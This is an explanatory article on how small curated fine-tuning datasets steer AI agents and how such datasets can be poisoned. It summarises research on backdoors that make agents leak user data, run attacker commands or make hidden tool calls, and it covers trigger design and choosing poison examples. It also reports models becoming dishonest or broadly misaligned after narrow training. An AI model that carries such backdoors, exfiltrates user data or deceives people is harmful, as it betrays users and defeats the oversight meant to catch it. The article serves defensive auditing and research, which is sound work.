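# Securing and auditing small curated datasets that steer AI agents

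## What are small curated datasets, and how do they steer an agent?

A small curated dataset is a hand-picked set of tens to a few thousand training examples that a developer uses to shape how an existing language model behaves. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and pastes the output back into the text, and the model continues from there until the task is done. Developers adapt general models to this work partly by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For agents, each example is usually a trajectory, which is the full record of the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results from one task.

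These datasets matter for security because a few dozen trajectories can visibly change how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) approaches tasks. This makes them an inexpensive way to improve an agent, but anyone who tampers with the file, or overlooks a bad habit recorded in it, may change the agent too.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's trajectories is the most common way to train tool-using agents, according to *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026). The model that produces the trajectories is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student.

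### One trajectory, and what training on it does

Suppose a user asks an agent to find and fix the bug that makes a web shop's order totals come out a cent short. The agent writes that rounding is a likely cause and that the test suite should show where. It then calls a tool to run the tests. The output shows that one test failed at line 40 of the file that computes totals, where the program produced 19.98 instead of 19.99. The agent then opens that file at line 40. A real trajectory continues like this, sometimes for more than a hundred tool calls.

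Fine-tuning turns the record into a series of prediction exercises. At each step the model receives everything up to that point, and training adjusts the parameters so that the recorded next action becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{<t})$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, q is the instruction, a_t is the action at step t (including reasoning), and o is the tool results received so far. π_θ(…) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded action, given everything before it. Averaged over the trajectories in the set, the expression above is essentially the loss used in both *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a project on long software tasks, and *MiroThinker* (2025), an open research agent.

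Suppose the untrained model gives opening the right file a probability of 2%. That step then adds −log 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. After training raises the probability to 60%, the step adds only 0.5. In practice the program does this for each token and goes through the dataset several times. The loss measures only how closely the model matches the record, not whether the shop's totals are right, so the model learns to copy careless work just as efficiently as careful work.

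The tool results appear only after the vertical bar, as part of what the model conditions on. No tool runs during this training. In *MiroThinker*, the recorded results serve only as context, while the model imitates the thoughts and actions. The student therefore learns what to do after reading a test report, not how to write one. Leaving tool results out of the loss is common but not universal. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) notes that earlier agent datasets typically put the loss on the whole text.

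One trajectory also supplies several training examples. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a dataset in which 1,078 successful trajectories yielded 5,017 pairs of history and next response. Counting trajectories therefore understates how many decisions the student model is trained on.

An agent has to condition on results to be useful, for example by opening the file that the failed test points to. But the formula doesn't distinguish a good reason for an action from a coincidence. If a certain phrase in the results always precedes a certain command in the training data, making that command more likely after the phrase lowers the loss, even if the phrase is unrelated to the task. Text in a tool result can therefore become a cue for an action, and a working agent's tool results include web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote.

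An agent's behavior can start to shift within a few hundred examples. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 bug-repair trajectories. Before training, the model answered a bug report with a neatly formatted essay instead of acting like an agent. After 500 trajectories, it began as agents do, by saying it would first look into the problem. After 1,000, its first response was close in style to a real agent's, but fewer than 1% of first responses included an actual edit or shell command within the 300 tokens allowed. After 2,000, about a third did. On good trajectories held out from training, the loss per token fell from 0.91 to 0.47 with the first 500 examples, which means the probability the model typically assigned to the recorded next token rose from about 40% to about 62%.

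### LIMI and its 78 examples

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for small agent datasets in *LIMI* ("Less Is More for Intelligent Agency"). They built on two earlier projects. LIMA (2023) turned a language model into a competent assistant with 1,000 curated prompts and responses, and LIMO (2025) used 817 examples to bring out complex mathematical reasoning. Using 78 trajectories from software development and research work, Xiao and colleagues concluded that a small dataset can be enough for agents too.

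Sixty of the 78 tasks came from the real work of developers and researchers. The team chose the other 18 from several thousand task descriptions that GPT-5 wrote based on pull requests (proposed code changes) in popular GitHub projects, keeping those that best suited the two fields. Four doctoral students then worked through all 78 tasks with GPT-5, which acted as the agent inside a command-line program named SII CLI. They repeated each task until it succeeded. The trajectories average 42,400 tokens, and the longest is 152,000. The whole set is about 3.3 million tokens, which a person could in principle read in some weeks.

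The student was GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters. On AgencyBench, a test of long agent tasks, it scored 45.1% before the fine-tuning and 73.5% after. Other open models scored lower, with Qwen3-235B at 27.5%, Kimi-K2 at 24.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 11.9%. The team also fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on three existing agent datasets, one of which had 10,000 examples. The table shows the AgencyBench results alongside the unweighted mean of the seven scores that Xiao and colleagues list for benchmarks from outside their group.

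| Data added to GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench (%) | Mean of seven outside scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 | 45.6 |
| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2 | 43.5 |
| AFM web-agent set | 7,610 | 36.7 | 32.4 |
| AFM code-agent set | 10,000 | 47.8 | 38.0 |

The headline 53.7% improvement over the 10,000-example set is relative. The absolute gap is 25.7 percentage points, although the paper in one place also describes the 53.7 as "percentage points".

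The gain on AgencyBench is large, but the base model is the first reason for caution in interpreting it. GLM-4.5 was already built for reasoning, coding and agent work. Xiao and colleagues cite a tool-calling success rate of 90.6% for it and write that its training relied on large-scale data synthesis. The 78 examples were added after that training, so they can show how little data it takes to redirect a capable model, but not to create one.

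The second reason is the benchmark, AgencyBench, which the same group built. At the time it had ten tasks, each with several parts. GAIR, the laboratory behind LIMI, labels the benchmark "in-domain" on the model's public page, and the label is accurate. Many of the research tasks in the training set come from academic papers, including the group's own paper on theory of mind, and one AgencyBench task has the agent compare models on DynToM, the dataset from that paper. This shows that the training set and the benchmark were closely related, though not that any test question leaked into the training data.

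The trajectories also came from SII CLI, the same program the evaluation ran in. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, found that agents do substantially worse when the format of their training data differs from the format they are used in. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed a "home-field advantage" on the enlarged AgencyBench for models running in their native framework. Some of LIMI's 28 points probably come from the student learning to use one particular tool, but no published experiment has measured how many.

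Outside the training domain, the gain shrinks to the 3.5 points in the table's last column. Without the command-line program, it shrinks to 1.3 points, from 48.7 to 50.0. GAIR reports that smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, also gained less outside the training domain, between 0.6 and 1.9 points. The enlarged AgencyBench has 138 tasks, but its main results do not include LIMI, so the striking result is still based on the original ten tasks.

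The table suggests that the comparison with 10,000 examples is weak. Two of the three rival sets left GLM-4.5 worse on AgencyBench than no fine-tuning, and the 10,000-example set lowered its mean on the outside benchmarks by four points. Beating these sets shows only that they were unsuitable training data. A set of 260 examples produced the worst AgencyBench score, so the winning set's small size doesn't explain its success either.

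### Do few examples suffice? The tests of 2026

*daVinci-Agency*, GAIR's sequel, found a similar but smaller effect. It fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 239 trajectories, each following a chain of related code changes through up to five stages. The average over six scores rose from 44.1 to 47.5. Most of the gain came from a tool-use test called Toolathlon (15.7 to 23.1) and a scientific-coding test, while one customer-service score fell slightly. Three Qwen3 models gained about a point or less. The teacher was GLM-4.6 itself, so the improvement cannot come from copying a stronger model. Larger datasets again lowered the average, to 37.3 with 66,000 trajectories from a bug-fixing collection and to 31.5 with 2,786 single-change tasks from the project's own pipeline. This is good evidence that the content of the examples matters more than their number, at least when the student is already strong.

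How much a model gains from a small dataset depends heavily on what it could already do. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) trained models of different sizes on 752 carefully filtered Python trajectories and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software bugs. A 30-billion-parameter model went from 26.6% to 43.4%, and one with about 100 billion parameters went from 42.2% to 48.4%. Two models above 200 billion gained only around two points each, which the CodeArts team attributes to the benchmark leaving them little room to improve. But one of those two, GLM-4.7, gained much more in ArkTS, a programming language with little public code. After training on 924 trajectories, the share of its ArkTS projects that compiled rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. So a few hundred examples can still teach a large model something if they cover material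 that its earlier training barely included.

For weak student models, the number of examples matters more than how carefully they are selected. Han found that, with 500 examples, training on the best-scoring trajectories gave a loss only 0.7% lower than training on randomly chosen ones, a difference well within chance. Doubling the number of examples cut the loss by nearly 13%. Careful selection began to help only at 2,000 examples, where the gap was 3.6%. The study used one model and one source of data, and it relied on one main measure because models of that size solve about 1% of SWE-bench tasks, which leaves little else to measure. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a general law that less is more.

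Larger experiments have produced results consistent with Han's. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) reports steady gains on SWE-bench Verified as its trajectory set grows. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 controlled experiments on how to build such data and were still seeing gains at 100,000 trajectories. When they expanded the set from about 32,000 to 100,000 trajectories, their 32-billion-parameter student model gained 7.7 points on a SWE-bench sample and 5 on a test of terminal work. But gains plateaued when the team added more runs of the same tasks, and resumed only when it varied the task descriptions.

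The same experiments give the best evidence that curation steers an agent. Raoof and colleagues held the dataset at 10,000 trajectories and varied only the source of the tasks. Across the 95 sources they tried, the student's score on the SWE-bench sample ranged from zero to 32%. Synthetic software bugs improved bug fixing, while questions that people had posted about their computers improved terminal work. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five teachers they tried but produced the weakest students.

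These results support a narrower claim than LIMI's. A few dozen to a few hundred trajectories can bring out and redirect abilities that a model already has, most visibly in the setting where the trajectories were recorded. Building broad ability takes far more data. The narrower claim is the relevant one for security, because an attacker only wants to redirect existing abilities. The next section discusses how a few bad examples can also be enough.

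### Where small sets sit in the training of current agents

A modern agent is trained on far more than the 78 files in LIMI. Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of tokens of general text, then fine-tune it. The agent portion of the fine-tuning data alone can be large. For example, the open collection of terminal work in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) holds 59,407 trajectories. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a fine-tuning stage that processes 33 million tokens in each batch, which is the text used for one update of the model's parameters. All of LIMI would fill a tenth of one such batch.

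Developers also mix agent examples with other data. *ZGCM-1* found that fine-tuning on agent data alone made the agent worse, and that mixing in general instructions restored its performance. These mixtures can include examples targeted by hand at particular mistakes. For *Motif 3*, the developers used a preliminary model to find the decisions where failed runs went wrong, then added related cases with corrected actions to the main corpus.

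Reinforcement learning usually follows fine-tuning. The model attempts tasks itself, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the moves in successful attempts more probable. This can change the behavior learned in fine-tuning. In experiments by Raoof and colleagues, it replaced long loops of thinking and searching with a compact routine of exploring, patching and submitting. But at any scale, reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model sometimes does already, which depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. When the team applied it directly to an 8-billion-parameter model, the average over three benchmarks rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%. When they first fine-tuned the same model on some 10,000 trajectories, reinforcement learning raised the average from 15.1% to 21.7%. They ran this only at the 8-billion scale, and a stronger base model might need less fine-tuning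 first.

A small set therefore probably has the most influence when it is the last data a model is trained on, as when a company fine-tunes a finished open model on a few hundred of its own trajectories and deploys it. In a developer's large training mixture, the same examples are diluted by millions of tokens of other data, and later training may weaken or overwrite what they taught. Whether later training does this to a planted behavior has to be tested, because it can't be predicted from the size of the set alone.

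### Terms for what can go wrong

Poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change the trained model's behavior. The alteration may plant a backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only when a certain cue, called the trigger, is present. A chatbot's trigger has to be in what the user types or in the developer's standing instructions. An agent also reads tool results, so its trigger can be in those too.

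A side effect is an unintended change in behavior outside the subject of the training data. LIMI's comparisons contain a mild example: after training on the 10,000 code-agent examples, GLM-4.5 fell from 36.8% to 16.7% on a test of retail customer service. Poisoning and side effects can look alike, but they differ in intent, and this affects the remedy. Controls on who may edit a file do not prevent a flaw that an honest author adds by accident. When the cause is unknown or irrelevant, the term behavioral implant covers any hidden disposition that training data put into a model, whether planted or accidental. One way this can happen is subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data that does not mention the trait.

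Defenders can check a dataset before a model trains on it (data screening) or test the trained model for hidden behavior, with or without access to its internals (a model audit). Provenance is the record of who or what made a piece of data and what has happened to it since. An attestation is a signed statement, which others can check, that a record or computation is what it is said to be.

Four rates recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of test cases with the trigger present in which the planted behavior occurs. It should be read alongside the task success rate, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes, because users would soon notice a backdoor that also ruined the agent's normal work. For detectors, the true positive rate is the share of bad items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good items that it flags by mistake.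 When poisoned items are rare, even a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags mostly good items. If 10 of 1,000 trajectories are poisoned, it will flag about 9 poisoned ones and 50 good ones.

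## How many poisoned examples does it take to plant a backdoor?

Researchers used to express how much data an attacker could poison as a percentage of the training set. At 0.1%, an attacker would need to poison only four files in a set of 4,000 trajectories, but billions of tokens in a pretraining set of trillions, which is more than most attackers could hope to insert. If an attack's success depended on this percentage, larger training sets would be harder to poison.

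Experiments since 2025 mostly show that, for a backdoor with a clear trigger, the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the data. The number needed ranges from two to about a thousand, depending on the planted behavior, the training method and the particular examples. None of the experiments measured it in a set as small as LIMI's 78 trajectories.

### Pretraining: 250 documents at every model size

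The gap between count and share is widest in pretraining, because there is so much clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, which trained the model to write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

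To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, token by token, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents total about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after about the same number of poisoned documents.

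In a second series of runs, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned text directly. They continued training a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on mixtures with between 0.1% and 5% poisoned text. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. It needed more samples only when the team put many in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so samples that share an update have less effect. This hypothesis is relevant to small datasets because they produce few updates.

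### Fine-tuning: often a few dozen

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues chose a more harmful behavior, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with dangerous requests when the trigger was present. For every poisoned sample, they added a dangerous request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so that the model could learn to comply only when it saw the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the number of poisoned samples the attack needed. In one run with 100 poisoned samples among 1,000, the model complied with 96% of the dangerous requests with the trigger and refused all those without it.

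The team found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for another kind of backdoor, in sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

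Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the Llama results, with β for the number of poisoned samples and n for the size of the whole set:

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

As β grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and the attack success rate climbs toward a ceiling of 86%. The size of the set has only a weak effect. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000, so an attacker needs only about four more samples when the developer collects a hundred times more clean data. The formula summarizes one experiment, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other functions would fit about as well and that small changes to the data could produce a different one.

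The threshold also depends on the training settings. In sets of 1,000 samples, the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20 as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) rose sixteenfold. Developers usually choose the learning rate without considering poisoning.

### An agent that leaks its user's data

Gibberish and German outputs are easy to measure, but an attacker is more likely to want an agent to act. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) used two standard agent benchmarks to test whether a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor that triggers an action.

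In τ-Bench, the agent uses a shop's tools to serve simulated customers, for instance by looking up an order or changing an address. The team built the training set from about 4,000 successful runs on 500 practice tasks, with Qwen-2.5-72B as the agent and GPT-4o as the customer. They then trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and later 14 and 32 billion, and tested them all on 115 new tasks.

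In WebArena, where the agent operates websites, the training set was an existing collection of 45,000 examples, each pairing a single web page with the action that followed. The student models were Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the test used a subset of 165 tasks.

The backdoor was meant to make the agent leak data by sending the user's details or request to an outside server when a certain text appeared in a tool result or on a web page. An attack counted as successful if the agent sent the data to the attacker's address. Boisvert and colleagues studied three ways to introduce the backdoor: altering the training set directly, publishing a base model that already has it, and planting instructions in the websites or tools that a teacher uses while it records trajectories. The following results are for altering the training set directly.

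| Test | Poisoned examples | Share of the set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | just above zero |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

On τ-Bench, increasing the number of poisoned trajectories from 80 to 100 turned a failed attack into a nearly perfect one. Such a sharp threshold makes partial cleaning risky. Removing 20 of 100 poisoned trajectories would have stopped the leak, but removing 100 of 200 would have had almost no effect. The exact threshold is less certain than the jump suggests, because each setting had only three trials.

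Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned trajectories (5%), the 3-billion-parameter model leaked data in 47% of tasks, and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models each leaked it in about 99.7%. The backdoor also carried over to tasks the poisoned examples didn't cover. After training on poisoned shop trajectories, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of airline tasks, but the 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 1%.

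Ordinary testing would not have made a developer suspicious. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the shop tasks before fine-tuning, 41.7% after fine-tuning on clean data and 35.4% after fine-tuning on the set with 5% poison. Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned models as matching the clean ones, which slightly overstates the similarity, since the gap of six points is larger than the margin of about 2.6 on each figure. But a developer who has only the poisoned set has no clean model for comparison, and sees an agent that improved by 13 points.

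Stealth depends on whether the planted action fits the task. When the team instead trained the web agent to visit an attacker's website, the attack worked in 69% of cases and the task success rate dropped to 5%.

### Why the thresholds differ

In other experiments, count also mattered more than share, but the threshold was different. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B 161 times to make a hidden tool call, each time with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as planted only if its attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when those examples made up nearly half of the set. Success became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples, ten times the τ-Bench threshold for a similar behavior in a model of similar size.

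The same runs also show an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. Clean examples teach the model to show the behavior only when the trigger appears. If the poisoned examples outnumber them, the agent starts making the call in ordinary work too, where someone may notice.

#### The choice of examples

Part of the disagreement may come from which examples an attacker uses. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% at the same number of poisoned examples, depending only on which ones were used. One test used a shopping agent built on Qwen3-4B and about 350 clean trajectories. The planted behavior was to buy a particular expensive item whenever a user asked for a certain kind of product. Most pairs of poisoned trajectories had no effect, but a few pairs did plant the behavior.

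The smallest number of poisoned examples that worked in any of these studies is two trajectories among 350, a dataset about as large as one a company might record for itself. This result also changes how to read the other thresholds, which were measured with more or less arbitrary poisoned examples. An attacker who can test many selections on their own model may need far fewer, so one experiment in which 40 poisoned examples did no harm doesn't show that 40 is safe.

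#### Repetition and training method

A model usually goes through a small dataset several times during training, so it sees each poisoned example more than once. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) put 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones and trained 12 open models on them for up to six passes. The task itself served as the trigger. When asked for a poem, for example, the model was meant to include a particular year, animal, place or name. Averaged over 16 versions of the attack, the models did so in 38.8% of poems. With the version that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 models did so in more than 70% of poems, and the highest rate was 91.5%. On average, the planted words appeared in under 0.5% of answers to other tasks.

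Counting total exposures, or examples multiplied by passes, does not reconcile the results either. Ten examples seen six times make 60 exposures, close to the 50 to 90 samples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed in a single pass. But the 40 poisoned τ-Bench trajectories had no effect after five passes, or 200 exposures.

The training method made a larger difference than the choice of model. Most of the runs by Sun and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning spreads the poisoned signal too thinly, but the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, which may account for part of the gap. Full fine-tuning does not always prevent backdoors, since Boisvert and colleagues used it for their data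 leak.

Computing the loss over the whole text, including the instructions, also cut the average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. As the previous section mentioned, agent developers differ on this setting, so they may be changing their exposure to poisoning without knowing it.

In *PoisonForge*, attacks succeeded about twice as often when each poisoned answer repeated the planted word instead of using it once. The success rate fell from 34% to 11% as the answers grew from 100 to 1,000 words. This drop could mean that long agent trajectories are harder to poison, although a trajectory with a hundred tool calls also has room for many repetitions.

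#### The trigger and the complexity of the behavior

Natural triggers are much easier to plant than random ones. In the web setting, Boisvert and colleagues compared ordinary prose with a random-looking string of about the same length, each in 5% of the examples. The prose trigger worked 98.2% of the time and the random one 8.4%. Putting the random trigger in 25% of the examples made it work 59% of the time, but roughly halved the agent's task success rate. Searching for odd strings is therefore a poor way to find backdoors, because the triggers that need the fewest examples look the most normal.

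Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) found a similar gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their experiment is also the clearest sign that 250 documents is not a universal figure. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The planted behavior was to run the attacker's command. They gave each agent 32 attempts per test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the command. Against the largest agent, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was one that occurs naturally in the user's request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string.

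Here, a share of 0.1% corresponds to some 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, still ten times what Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run. The two studies also tested at different points, since Hu and colleagues first put their models through a full course of clean training. Even so, planting a specific action that lasts until deployment appears to take far more poisoned examples than planting gibberish that is measured right away. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, is similarly cautious, and treats the result of Souly and colleagues as evidence about gibberish in models far smaller than the largest in use, not about complex data theft.

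#### Model size and family

None of these experiments found that larger models resist poisoning better. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate with the natural trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Sun and colleagues saw no significant effect of size between 2 and 32 billion parameters. In the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, that number was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

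The model's family may matter more. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, includes a rerun of an older attack, BadAgent, using 156 clean examples and either 31 or 156 poisoned ones. With 31 poisoned examples, Qwen models learned the backdoor less readily than Llama models. Full fine-tuning of the larger models also tended to make the planted behavior appear without the trigger. As in *SilentCall*, combining many poisoned examples with few clean ones made the backdoor easier to notice.

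### When the share matters

The count rule has at least one clear exception. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) studied a hidden preference instead of a triggered action. They instructed a teacher model to be fond of a person, country or religion while it wrote short answers to everyday prompts, then removed every answer that referred to that subject. Student models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the fondness. The next section discusses how this is possible.

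Draganov and colleagues tested what determines the strength of the effect by training Gemma-3 on sets of 5,000 and 10,000 answers, each a mix of poisoned and clean ones. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked just as well as one with 4,000 among 10,000, so doubling the number of poisoned answers did not strengthen the effect when their share stayed at 40%. They point out that this contradicts the earlier finding on backdoors.

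The two results are probably compatible, because one involves a backdoor and the other a general preference. Clean examples do not contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the behavior it triggers. A general preference can affect any answer, so every neutral answer in the training set counteracts it. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it covered only one preference in one model. If the explanation is right, adding clean data is a reasonable defense against diffuse influences but a poor one against backdoors.

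Here too, the outcome depended on more than the share of poisoned examples. With 5,000 poisoned answers, the student named the teacher's favorite more than half the time when the prompts were open-ended, but less than 20% of the time when the prompts left less room for variation.

### Sets of 78, 400 and 4,000 examples

The table below applies the measured thresholds to three dataset sizes. The number of poisoned examples is fixed in the first three rows, and their share of the dataset is fixed in the last three. The τ-Bench result appears under both rules because it comes from a single dataset size, which isn't enough to show which rule applies.

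| Rule and source | Set of 78 | Set of 400 | Set of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 examples (Tan and colleagues) | 50 (64%) | 50 (12.5%) | 50 (1.25%) |
| 100 examples (Boisvert and colleagues) | impossible | 100 (25%) | 100 (2.5%) |
| 1,000 examples (*SilentCall*) | impossible | impossible | 1,000 (25%) |
| 1% (Sun and colleagues) | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| 2.5% (Boisvert and colleagues) | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 40% (Draganov and colleagues) | 31 | 160 | 1,600 |

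For a dataset of 4,000 examples, estimates of how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs already differ by a factor of 40. The 1% rate that planted a word in poems would mean 40 poisoned examples, but that number had no effect on τ-Bench.

If a backdoor takes 100 poisoned examples, an attacker has to control a quarter of a 400-trajectory set, which requires a corrupt supplier or a compromised teacher. If it takes only 1% of the set, four trajectories are enough, and one careless or dishonest contributor could supply them. The closest direct evidence is the shopping agent from *Pick Your Poison*, which was trained on two poisoned trajectories and about 350 clean ones. It supports the lower estimate when the attacker chooses well.

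For a dataset of 78 examples, the count rules seem reassuring, because an attacker who has to supply 50 of them would be writing most of the dataset. The Llama formula gives a similar answer if extended down to n = 78. The attacker would need about 27 poisoned samples plus, under that experiment's design, 27 matching refusals, which together would fill more than two thirds of the set.

However, thresholds measured in large sets don't carry over directly to a set of 78 examples. The formula is based on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 short question-and-answer samples, and a set like LIMI differs from those in several ways. With 32 examples per batch, 78 examples produce three updates per pass, compared with 125 for a set of 4,000. If a backdoor needs a certain number of separate updates, the small set is harder to poison. But a developer who compensates with more passes or a higher learning rate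 probably makes the attack easier too.

However, an attacker might need fewer examples if each one is a long trajectory, because a single trajectory may record more than a hundred decisions. Each WebArena example was a single step, so the threshold of 225 poisoned examples amounts to 225 decisions, which a few long trajectories could contain. None of these experiments tested whether many poisoned steps in one trajectory have the same effect as many poisoned trajectories.

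The largest open model in these experiments is also much smaller than GLM-4.5, the model LIMI trained. It has 32 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many. Larger models have generally learned planted behaviors from the same amount of poisoned data or less. Until someone repeats the poisoning experiments on a model the size of GLM-4.5, there is no measured number of bad trajectories that a developer with a 78-example set can safely overlook.

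## Can harmless-looking data change an agent's behavior?

Most of the poisoned examples in the previous section contained the behavior the attacker wanted. Data can also change a model when no single example shows the new behavior, sometimes without anyone intending it.

### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, its report on testing the model, describes a side effect of training the previous commercial model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that a training component on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, such as scammers, had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty. The company left this component out of Opus 4.8's training.

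The difference was visible in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year, finding suppliers by email and setting prices. Andon Labs, which built the test, found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the concerning conduct discussed in earlier system cards, but the new model also made less money.

| Effort setting | Final balance, Opus 4.7 | Final balance, Opus 4.8 | Change |
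|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

Anthropic's explanation is that Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. The company is working on new training to restore the model's business skills while keeping it honest.

The two models differ in more than this component, so the table gives only a rough idea of what was lost by removing it. Anthropic says it monitors how different training environments affect alignment, but its explanation of the removal doesn't describe the tests that linked the component to dishonesty or give the component's size. The word "environments" suggests reinforcement learning tasks, in which case there may have been no file of recorded examples to inspect. The case is good evidence that useful-sounding training can make a deployed model less honest, but it doesn't show how few examples that takes.

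### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned (for example, recommending that AI should enslave humans), compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The term emergent misalignment now refers to this spread from a narrow bad habit to broadly bad conduct.

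That dataset looks harmless only to a reviewer who doesn't check the code, since a programmer could spot the flaws. But the flaws alone don't explain the effect. When the user in each example asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same kind of code left the model's other answers normal. The model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip a security hole into a stranger's program. The effect was much weaker with only 500 distinct examples.

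A later experiment got a large effect from fewer examples, all of them harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 208 bird names that were used in the nineteenth century but have since changed. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century in about 60% of its answers to unrelated questions. For instance, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

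The same team showed how an attacker could exploit this. They wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs that match Hitler's biography, each harmless and not enough on its own to identify him. After training on all 90, the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

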